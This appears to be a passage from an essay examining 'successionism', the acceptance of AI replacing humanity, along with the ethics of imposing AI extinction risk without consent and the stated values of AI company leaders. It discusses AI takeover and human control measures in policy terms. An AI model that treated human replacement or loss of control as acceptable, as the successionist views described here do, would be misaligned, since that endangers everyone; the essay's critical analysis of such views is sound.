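In his argument with Page, Musk made the modest request that humans survive, so he needed loyalty to one's species to justify only self-defense. Loyalty can do that much more easily than it can justify cruelty. It probably can't justify torturing a conscious AI for fun, just as loyalty to one's family can't justify torturing the neighbors.

The charge of speciesism is also too weak to support replacement. Someone who gives equal weight to the interests of humans and AI still has to count eight billion human deaths in full. Singer's equal concern for pigs doesn't imply that we should kill farmers to make room for more pigs. And when people decide whether to build an AI, it doesn't exist yet and has no interests, while humans already exist and mostly want to keep living. A person who prefers AI minds simply because they are AI is also a speciesist in the ordinary sense.

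### A comforting belief

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks successionism spreads for reasons that have little to do with its merits. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could kill everyone, but like nearly everyone, they want to be the heroes of their own stories. Successionism eases this conflict by letting them see a possible crime as a contribution to cosmic evolution. Kulveit expects ideas that offer such relief to catch on whether or not they are true, and he thinks this one is false and dangerous.

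His explanation is plausible, but it would be easy to misuse. Readers objected that one could explain almost any belief this way. For example, people might believe that AI is dangerous because it lets them feel they know a momentous secret. One reader doubted that successionists feel any tension, since many may never have taken the dangers seriously enough to be upset. The explanation also fits some successionists badly, such as Moravec, who was writing in the 1980s, when AI threatened nobody and he had no guilt to relieve.

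Kulveit's claim is most useful for working out whether an engineer's successionism came before or after his work on AI. If he became a successionist after years of building AI, the belief can't be why he started, though it may help explain why he continues. The belief would be more convincing as a motive if he had held it before his career depended on it, or if he said he would be just as pleased to see a rival's AI replace humanity.

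### How common the view is

Vox has the best reporting on successionists inside the industry. In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, argued that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

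So at least one person at a leading company appears to hold the view in a strong form. It is much harder to tell how many others do. People can attend a symposium without agreeing with its theme, as Carson did, and Vox found that the guests disagreed. Some hoped to enhance humanity or merge it with machines rather than end it. An event about worthy successors also attracts people who already like the idea, so the guests' views are weak evidence of views at Anthropic.

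Vox also points to famous supporters of e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup program Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Sam Altman once told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which reads like a joke between rivals. These examples are signs of enthusiasm for fast technological progress, but none is explicitly about replacing humanity.

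Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* draws on David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay, which quotes Sutton. Price calls people with such views the "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's headline goes well beyond Sutton's remarks, which he made openly and which express acceptance more than hope.

Resignation may be more common than successionism. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone building AI at a big lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome" but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard such a handover as one of the better possibilities. They would give up control to survive, which is nearly the opposite of accepting extinction. Shapiro (2026), a former successionist, writes in *AI is not your tool or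 slave. It is your successor* that successionism's supporters are growing in number but still few. This is also an impression, but it fits the other reports.

Musk's position has been less clear than his story about Page suggests. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

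Many people took this as a conversion. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more cautious and noted that Musk still worries about AI safety. Musk did not say in the post whether humans would still be around.

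Musk addressed that question two months later on the Tablet podcast. He expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, but he didn't think humans should step aside. He prefers the future in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. This is good evidence that he isn't a successionist. But one of his reasons is less reassuring. He said nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, so humans should remain as its safety net. That reason would disappear if AI later proved perfectly reliable, leaving only his loyalty to what he calls team human.

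### What a stated risk reveals about its speaker

A person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on which outcomes they consider catastrophic. Someone who would welcome replacement by AI has no reason to count it as one. Suppose an executive sees a 15 percent chance that a thriving AI civilization replaces humanity and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves nothing of value. He should put the chance of a bad outcome at 10 percent if he thinks replacement would be fine, and at 25 percent if he thinks it would be terrible.

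Stating a high risk is therefore some evidence that the speaker is not a successionist. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI leader in ten is a successionist, and that successionists are a third as likely as other leaders to say there is a 25 percent chance of things going badly. Then fewer than one in 25 of the leaders who say so would be successionists.

The strength of this evidence depends on the wording. Amodei spoke of things going "really, really badly" and Musk of AI that "goes bad", so both were judging the outcomes as well as predicting them. Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which shows that he considers extinction bad. Hubinger's statement that AI "could kill all humans" reveals less about his values, because a successionist could agree with it and be less upset. But he made it as a warning, and people don't usually warn others about something they would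 welcome. A successionist might also use the word "catastrophe" in its ordinary sense to avoid confusing his audience or causing a scandal.

The same reasoning makes a low stated risk less reassuring. Page, as Tegmark describes him, thought the outcome would almost certainly be good, and he might have said so even if he had expected no humans to survive. Anyone who asks an AI executive for a p(doom) should also ask how likely humans are to survive.

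## Imposing the risk on people who have not agreed

Nobody building superintelligence has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk. Even if a builder's choice to accept it is coherent, that doesn't settle whether he may risk other people's lives. A gambler can coherently prefer a good bet to keeping his savings, but he may not bet his neighbor's savings unless the neighbor agrees, however good the odds.

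A builder who prefers this gamble needs a further premise before taking it for everyone, either that the total benefit is large enough to justify imposing the risk or that other people's agreement doesn't matter. Someone who wants abundance or longer life for everyone can appeal to the total benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* does this by looking for the highest risk that a benevolent planner would tolerate, since such a planner doesn't need to ask anyone. Someone who cares little about future generations counts them less toward the total but still relies on it.

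A builder who wants a legacy or wants to be there can't use this premise because the reward goes to him alone, so he has to think that other people's agreement doesn't matter. A successionist can appeal to total benefit, but in the outcome he is willing to accept, the benefit goes to AI minds and the people who die get nothing.

### Roulette and surgery

Some critics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, compare AI development to Russian roulette. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills the player about 17 percent of the time, which is near the middle of Amodei's range. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misplaced and prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery. In his example, a patient has advanced heart disease and can expect to live several more months. A bypass operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Whether he should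 have it depends on his attitude to risk, how much he cares about later years, and whether a more skillful surgeon may soon be available.

Surgery is a better analogy than Russian roulette for what happens if people refuse. A roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, and surviving a round wins him nothing he didn't already have, so his break-even risk is zero. People who refuse superintelligence still face ageing and disease. But the surgery analogy exaggerates the urgency, because Bostrom's heart patient has months to live and the average person in Bostrom's model has 40 years. Surgeons also know the odds from thousands of earlier operations and can learn from a patient's death, whereas nobody has launched a superintelligence before and a launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

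In terms of who decides, building risky AI is more like playing Russian roulette with other people's heads than like having heart surgery. A competent heart patient chooses for herself and has the right to refuse even an operation that would almost certainly save her life. A surgeon who drugged her and operated anyway would wrong her even if the operation cured her. Bostrom's arithmetic could therefore be right about every person on Earth and still not justify going ahead without their consent. Doctors do treat unconscious patients in emergencies, on the assumption that they would agree, but most people are conscious and AI developers could ask them.

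Suppose a doctor believes that everyone in a town has a slow, fatal disease. He has a treatment that works only if the whole town takes it, so he plans to put it in the water supply. The treatment has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise they will live for centuries. He will drink the water too, which is good evidence that he believes in the treatment. But that gives him no right to treat the others, who include people who are dying, six-year-olds, and people who have told him to stop.

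### Häggström's argument for consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström points out that the taxi driver who wants to jump the drawbridge at least asks his passengers, while Sam Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives OpenAI may be risking. The obvious remedy is informed consent, the rule in medicine that patients must understand and accept a treatment before they get it.

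Häggström, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, sees a difficulty in extending this rule to technology. If everyone has to agree, each person has a veto, and almost any project that affects many people becomes impossible. If not everyone has to agree, some people bear the risk without being able to opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

Häggström therefore gives up on unanimity and asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". This would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks companies would need this consent even if the technology killed nobody, because success would disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society.

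In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 criticism of Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström is more specific about how many people have to agree. He asks for a "solid majority of the world's population" and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He is right about that. Bostrom discusses people's interests at length and notes that their stated preferences may differ from those interests, but he doesn't consider whether people would have to agree. His defenders can reply that he was only working out the implications of one moral view. Häggström finds that reply too easy, because he thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study now and what they leave for a future that may never come.

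A defender could also say that people would want the gamble if they thought about it clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He objects to paternalism that might kill everyone, though not to all paternalism.

Häggström weakens his argument more than he admits when he relaxes his requirement from unanimity to a majority. A patient who consents to surgery gives up only her own right not to be cut open. If 60 percent of the patients in a hospital vote for surgery, the surgeon still may not operate on the other 40 percent. A vote can make some decisions legitimate, such as taxes, but few people think a majority may vote away the lives of a minority. A solid majority is therefore better understood as a minimum requirement for builders than as enough to make the gamble permissible.

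A reader of *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that accepting a given probability of extinction is morally the same as being willing to kill that share of humanity, and that nobody may make that decision unilaterally. Someone replied by asking whether a 33 percent risk would be all right if the United Nations voted for it. Anyone who would still say no objects to the size of the risk as well as to who decides.

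Even majority consent would be very hard to get. More than a quarter of the world's people are children, and billions of adults live under governments that wouldn't let them vote freely on it. Voters would also need to know what the builders really think. If Coxon is right that executives soften their language in public, this softening makes informed consent harder to give.

### Deaths from doing nothing

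A builder can reply that nobody agreed to ageing either. Bostrom describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", because people also die under the status quo. If a majority blocks superintelligence, an 85-year-old who would gladly have taken the chance will die without getting it. Enforcing a ban might also require what Bostrom calls a strong control apparatus, which people would have to live under whether or not they had agreed to it.

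He is right that refusing has victims. But the 85-year-old's claim to be helped doesn't entitle her to a drug that has a 25 percent chance of killing her neighbors' children, even if she may be entitled to try any drug she likes at her own risk. Most people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. Similarly, it would be a terrible crime for a doctor to take a kidney from an unwilling visitor, even if a patient would die without it.

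Someone who judges actions only by their results can reject this distinction and say that deaths from ageing count just as much as deaths from AI. This position is consistent, but it also supports taking kidneys by force whenever that would save more lives. An executive who finds that repugnant can't use the same reasoning to justify building AI.

He can also point out that societies take risks without unanimous agreement. Airliners fly over the houses of people who never fly, and governments build roads knowing that drivers will kill pedestrians. But these risks are far smaller. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) puts the chance of dying on a commercial flight at one in 30 million. At that rate, a person would have to fly every day for more than 8,000 years to face a 10 percent risk of dying.

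People also get something back for most of the risks they bear. Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Other people's cars endanger pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians also ride in cars and eat food that came by road. Building superintelligence could meet this condition too, but only if taking the risk is to everyone's advantage.

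The nearest precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Häggström recounts that physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but a report on the problem still called further work "highly desirable". They went ahead without asking the public. This precedent doesn't show that they were right to take the risk. They were also at war, and they thought the chance of disaster was far below 10 percent.

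### Whether everyone gains

The lack of consent would matter less if the gamble improved everyone's prospects, because the builder would not be sacrificing some people for others. If all years of life count equally, someone with 70 years left could accept a risk of up to 95 percent for the chance of a 1,400-year life expectancy. A 25 percent risk would therefore give everyone now alive better prospects than never building AI.

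The result changes if people care less about later years. The table is based on the earlier 3 percent discount rate, with success bringing the same 1,400 years and no improvement in the quality of life.

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 40 | 28% |
| 60 | 15% |
| 70 | 10% |

At a 25 percent risk, anyone with more than about 44 years left to live loses in expectation. That is close to half of humanity, by Bostrom's figures for age and life expectancy. At a 10 percent risk, only people with more than 70 years left lose, and nearly all of them are small children. So the claim that everyone gains is almost true at the low end of Amodei's range but false for billions of people at the high end.

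Launching now leaves more people worse off if the alternative is waiting. If a year of research would lower the risk from 25 to 24 percent, a healthy man in his forties would gain from the wait, but someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year would lose, so no launch date is best for both.

People also want different things. The gamble may be bad for a woman who thinks 80 years is a full life, or who cares most about her grandchildren having children of their own. A builder can't learn such preferences from mortality statistics. Asking people respects their rights, and it is also the best way to find out whether they would gain.

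### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts. The old and the sick gain most from haste because they may not live through a delay. The poor and the miserable also gain, since they have less to lose and more to hope for. The young and comfortable are better off waiting. The effect of poverty can be large. If success would make life twice as good for someone with 60 years left, their break-even risk rises from 15 to 57 percent.

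Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for haste, because the people who gain most from it are often the worst off. He notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, in reply to the objection that poor countries might prefer delay because their populations are younger. Counting the years that people of all ages have left narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

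Bostrom's conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Giving priority to the people with the fewest years left favors the old, and therefore haste, while giving it to the people who have lived the fewest years so far favors the young, and therefore waiting. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it merely for having lived less.

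He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which again favors haste. In rich countries, he estimates, people of about 80 do worst by this measure, because centenarians have already lived longer and the young can look forward to decades of medical progress.

The example is convincing because both patients would otherwise die at the same age, but the people whose interests conflict over AI would die at different ages. Judged by total lifespan, a five-year-old killed in a catastrophe is far worse off than an 85-year-old who dies while the world waits, so comparing lifespans can also support caution. Young children die on the status quo path too, but nothing on it is likely to kill all of them at once.

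There is also little sign that old people want anyone to hurry on their behalf. In a March 2026 poll of Americans, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 39 percent of baby boomers were very concerned about AI, compared with 36 percent of Generation X and 31 percent of people born between 1928 and 1945. Another 41 percent of that oldest group were somewhat concerned. This is weak evidence, because a person can be concerned about AI and still want it soon. But a rich, healthy executive in his forties who hurries for the sake of the old is speaking for people who never chose him to do so.

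### What each person could object to

In T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether a principle can be reasonably rejected depends on comparing the objections of single individuals, not on total benefit, so a million small benefits can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Johann Frick, in his 2015 paper "Contractualism and Social Risk", argues that people's objections should depend on their prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a limp. The other gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

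Frick thinks doctors may use the riskier vaccine because, beforehand, it offers every child the better prospect. Judged after the event, the vaccine seems to be ruled out, since death is grounds for a much stronger objection than a limp. Frick's justification would fail if the doctors knew which 1,000 children would die, because the vaccine would then be against those children's interests from the start.

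Frick's view is a builder's best answer to the problem of consent. The AI gamble singles nobody out, so if it improved everyone's prospects, nobody would have this kind of objection to it. At a 25 percent risk, however, a 20-year-old with 60 years left can object in advance, because the gamble lowers the value of her remaining years from 27.8 present years to 24.4 (see table).

An old woman with 10 years left can also object if nobody builds AI. The gamble would raise her prospects from 8.6 present years to 24.4, so she loses 15.8 if it is refused, more than four times what the 20-year-old loses if it is accepted. If only the size of the loss matters, the old woman's objection is stronger and the builder may go ahead. The 20-year-old can answer that the builder might kill her, while someone who refuses to build only fails to rescue the old woman. Contractualism therefore can't settle the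 matter without a view on whether killing is worse than letting die, which the earlier reply about ageing also depends on.

### How much risk the public would accept

The most direct evidence is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. According to Noetel, half of them would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. By Bostrom's simple rule, the extra 20 years alone would justify a risk of 33 percent. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse such a risk even for a 1,000-year life. The survey makes his guess more believable but doesn't confirm it, because the benefit in the survey was much smaller.

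The same survey found that 80 percent would support a ten-year delay to lower the risk from 5 to 0.5 percent, and Noetel reports majority support even for delays of 50 years. The ten-year delay would save an expected 370 million of the people now alive, but about 620 million would die of other causes in the meantime. Someone who cared only about giving living people a chance at a much longer life should therefore oppose it. The respondents may doubt that AI would have saved those 620 million, or they may care about humanity's survival as well as their own.

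These are answers to unfamiliar questions, and Noetel paraphrases the wording. People might accept more risk for 1,400 years of life than for 20 extra years. He also reports that 94 percent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but this is less informative because it is easy to demand safety when nobody mentions the tradeoffs. Still, if half of Australians refuse a 1 percent risk for these benefits, no more than half would accept 10 percent, which is not a solid majority.

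American adults gave similar answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Majorities thought that the benefits of highly advanced AI were good reasons to develop it and that the risks were good reasons not to. Yet 64 percent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should do so until it is proven safe and controllable. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent could not meet that condition.

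Polls about AI in general are more mixed. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that 35 percent of 1,000 Americans surveyed in May 2026 agreed that "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks," while 37 percent disagreed and 27 percent did neither. Australians are more negative. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64 percent of Australians given two statements chose the one that said the potential risks to society outweigh the potential benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024. When Roy Morgan surveyed 1,413 Australians in October 2025, 61 percent said AI creates more problems than it solves for them personally. People answering such questions may be thinking about jobs or deepfakes, so the results are weak evidence of how much risk of extinction they would accept.

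All these surveys come from two rich countries, while many of the people with the most to gain live in poor ones. A builder might find more support in poor countries, but he would have to ask people there to find out.

He might also take the public's lack of interest as permission. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Although 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll came before Coxon's warning, so more voters may care now. Even if they don't, people can fail to campaign against a danger because they are busy with rent and medical bills, not because they agree to it.

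## What AI company leaders say they value

A builder who imposes a risk on everyone is easier to defend if he wants everyone to benefit. Building AI doesn't prove that he does, because each of the five value profiles can contribute to that decision. But each profile also predicts other behavior, which anyone can compare with what AI company leaders have said and done.

### What each profile predicts

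The table splits the personal legacy profile into two rows because someone who wants the credit would behave differently from someone who only wants to be there.

| Value profile | What it predicts besides building | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Plans for sharing the wealth, and patience about the launch date | Extra money does most for the poor, and a short delay costs little of a long prosperity |
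| Longer life | Urgency about disease, and interest in a short pause before release | People die during any delay, but a year of research on a finished system could save more lives than it costs |
| Low concern for future generations | Silence about them | People seldom bring up a loss they don't mind |
| Legacy | Reluctance to let a rival finish first, even a careful one | Only the winner gets the credit |
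| Being there to see it | Wanting superintelligence in one's own lifetime, from any company | A witness doesn't have to be the builder |
| Successionism | Little effort to keep humans in control | Permanent human control would prevent the succession |

Some of these predictions are much more useful than others. Suppose that 20 percent of executives want longer life above all, and that 90 percent of that group talk about curing disease. Perhaps 70 percent of the other executives talk about it too, because curing disease is popular. Hearing an executive mention it should then raise the chance that longer life is his main motive from 20 percent to only 24 percent. Silence about future generations is also weak evidence, since most people who sell things don't mention them. An executive who gave up the lead to a careful rival would reveal more, because someone who wanted the credit would rarely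 do that.

Even an act that requires sacrifice can't prove what a person values, because the same act can serve several values and also depends on the person's private beliefs. Executives also choose their public words partly for investors, regulators and recruits.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei has written more about his motives than the other leaders have, and he often returns to disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for illnesses that had affected him and his family, and that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most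 major diseases within five to ten years.

This is decent evidence that longer life matters to him, because he chose biology long before he had an AI company to defend. But he wants other things too. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) lists the five areas that excite him most, in this order: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He also passes one of the tests for a sincere interest in abundance, because he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. A pledge is weaker evidence than a gift, but an executive who mainly wanted to get rich would have little reason to make a pledge like this.

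Amodei's views on timing also fit the wish for longer life. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak models of the time. He compares this to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Now that the models are worth studying, he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could "greatly reduce the risk". Bostrom, counting only people now alive, similarly advises developing AI quickly and then slowing down. At today's death rate, a two-year delay is worthwhile for those people if it lowers a 25 percent risk by a little over one percentage point. Amodei presumably expects a larger reduction.

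The match with the prediction is only partial, though. In his essay, Amodei asks companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators check that they have, but he says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models.

Someone who cared a lot about future generations would also support slowing down, and would usually accept a much longer wait. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he objects that Amodei seems to expect a slowdown within the United States to be nearly enough. They could have the same values and still disagree about this, because Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

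Amodei does discuss the long-term future. *The Adolescence of Technology* begins with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei hopes our civilization will reach adulthood. The metaphor is weak evidence that he thinks extinction would matter beyond its effect on the people it killed, since someone who didn't think so would be less likely to choose it.

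The evidence counts more clearly against successionism. Amodei's plan for pacing AI is to place independent evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, and then seek agreements among companies and governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. These measures are meant to keep AI under human control, and someone happy to see AI take over would have little reason to support them.

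Whether leaders want a legacy is harder to judge. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he dislikes it when company leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Fortune reported that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he counts AI companies among the sources of danger. These statements count against a wish for personal glory, but only weakly, because a leader who wanted glory could easily say the same things.

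Amodei's call to slow down is ambiguous because of his position in the race. The media scholar Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when he made it. Slowing everyone down by the same amount would keep the leader in front. His support for a pause is ambiguous too. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he would accept only a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Both someone who feared catastrophe and someone who wanted to finish first would want this. Their choices would differ if a careful rival took the lead and Anthropic had to decide whether to help it, but that hasn't happened.

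Amodei also denies that he is accepting a gamble. He writes that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that people were wrong to imagine it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

He is right that the odds aren't fixed, but his 25 percent forecast should already account for how carefully people are likely to act. He gave the figure in September 2025, when Anthropic had been trying to make AI safer for more than four years, so he must have expected a substantial chance that those efforts would fail or that other companies would be careless. The question of what values could make it coherent to accept that risk remains unless he now thinks the overall risk is very small, and he hasn't said that.

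After Coxon's resignation, Amodei said on television that he agreed with Coxon. The columnist Parmy Olson argues in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) that if Amodei truly agreed, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially on AI that builds its own successors. She thinks the company could still be very valuable if it concentrated on helping businesses use its existing models. She also points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden details of how their models process information, for competitive reasons, which makes the models harder to monitor.

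The last point is the most damaging because it concerns something a safety-minded company could change without leaving the AI race. Her main argument is weaker, because someone could fully agree with Coxon's warning and still keep developing AI if they thought that stopping would leave the most dangerous work to less careful people.

### Elon Musk

Of all the profiles, longer life fits Musk's statements least well. In a March 2022 interview with *Insider*, he said that people shouldn't try to live for a very long time because society would stagnate. Most people don't change their minds, he argued, so new ideas win only when the old generation dies. Someone who held that view would be unlikely to risk human extinction to cure ageing.

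Elon Musk has also warned for years that low birth rates threaten civilization, and he wants a settlement on Mars so that humanity can survive a disaster on Earth. In August 2022 he recommended *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the interests of future generations should be a top moral priority. Musk called the book "a close match for my philosophy".

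If he meant it, he can hardly accept a 10 to 20 percent risk for the sake of living people's prosperity. The break-even risk was 2 percent in the earlier example where later generations hold nearly all the value and gain little from AI. His views could still be consistent if he expects AI to improve the distant future as well, or believes that his own choice makes little difference to the danger.

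Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. At the launch that July, he said that an AI built to be as curious as possible would favor humanity, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity". Someone who wanted AI to replace humans wouldn't need this argument, so it is evidence that he isn't a successionist. But it's a poor safety plan, because an AI could find people interesting and still treat them badly, as scientists can with laboratory mice. The plan also relies on the AI's attitude toward people rather than on their ability to control it, which is slightly closer to what a successionist would propose.

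Elon Musk's testimony in April 2026 makes his motives harder to judge. Axios reported that he told the court the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company but avoided elaborating, since SpaceX had recently acquired xAI and was in the quiet period before its share offering. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it.

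A person motivated by legacy value would want control, but so would a person who distrusted everyone else with a dangerous technology. In March 2023, Musk registered xAI as a company and signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A cynic would say he wanted time to catch up, though he said that June that he hadn't thought anyone would actually agree to pause.

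His remark in July 2025 about wanting to be alive to see what happens is still the best evidence that any leader values being present for the outcome. His conduct since then doesn't suggest that this is his main motive. If he only wanted to watch, he could let others build AI. He also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, as Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

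### Sam Altman

Altman mostly promises abundance. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that everyone's life in the future could be better than anyone's is now. If he believes this, he places a high value on success, and even billionaires would have something to gain. He could then, by the reasoning about new kinds of goods, accept a much higher risk than an executive who expects AI only to make existing goods cheaper.

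In March 2023 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he had also invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that wants to add ten years to healthy human lifespan. This is stronger evidence for the longer-life profile than an essay would be, because he was funding medical research that doesn't require superintelligence. In 2018 he paid a $10,000 deposit to a startup that hoped to preserve customers' brains, and told the same magazine that he assumed his own would be uploaded to the cloud. If he was serious, he wants a long future for himself, though the deposit was small for someone so rich.

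The hope of uploading a brain fits his interest in merging people with machines. In "The Merge", a blog post from December 2017, he wrote that humans might become the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He wanted to avoid this outcome, though the description sounds like successionism. He thought the best case was probably for humans and AI to merge, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. His hope of merging gives him a strong reason to fear a takeover.

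Altman has said little about posterity that helps distinguish between the value profiles. At the TED conference in April 2025, the interviewer asked whether becoming a father had changed how he thought about the stakes. He answered that he hadn't needed a child to care about not destroying the world. In February 2015, he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither statement shows whether he was thinking of the billions of people now alive or of everyone who might come later.

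In OpenAI's 2018 charter, the company promised that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. This is some evidence that legacy isn't its leaders' main motive, because someone who wanted the credit for himself would be reluctant to make that promise and very reluctant to keep it. But OpenAI has never had to keep it, and its leaders can always say that no rival is careful enough.

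In September 2026 Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, and he said OpenAI would not offer shares to the public that year. Olson notes that he announced both at the same time. Delaying the offering was costly if it would have succeeded, but it may also have been good business while the public was angry about AI, so the delay is weak evidence of which benefits he values.

### Demis Hassabis

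Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hasn't put a percentage on the risk of AI catastrophe. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He is a useful comparison because his conduct comes closest to what we would expect from someone who wants longer life.

In April 2025 Demis Hassabis told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI might help end disease, perhaps within a decade or so. In 2021 he had founded a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs with AI. It builds on AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. An executive who wants longer life should be funding narrower medical tools like these.

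He has also expressed regret about the pace of AI development, telling *The Guardian* in August 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers built more systems like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer". In a 2022 DeepMind podcast, he suggested that as systems approached human-level intelligence, developers might need to stop improving them for a while and bring in leading scientists and mathematicians to study them in detail. This is the short pause before release expected under the profile, and he proposed it before ChatGPT turned AI into a commercial race.

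But Google DeepMind has since released a series of powerful models. Hassabis answers to Google, so these releases are weaker evidence of what he wants than Musk's decisions at xAI are for Musk. His regret is also compatible with other values, such as concern for posterity, which would have been a reason to keep AI in the laboratory even longer. In June 2025, Hassabis told *Wired* that he looks forward to humans traveling to the stars and colonizing the galaxy. For someone who hopes for that, extinction would mean losing far more than the lives of people now alive.

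In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research group, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. A committed successionist, who wants AI to replace humanity, would be unlikely to sign it. The signatures are consistent with all the other profiles, including that of a leader who wants fame, since fame depends on people surviving.

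### "Others would build it anyway"

When leaders explain why they build something so dangerous, they most often say that somebody will build it regardless, and that the result will be worse if the careful people stay out. They are not appealing to any of these values when they say this.

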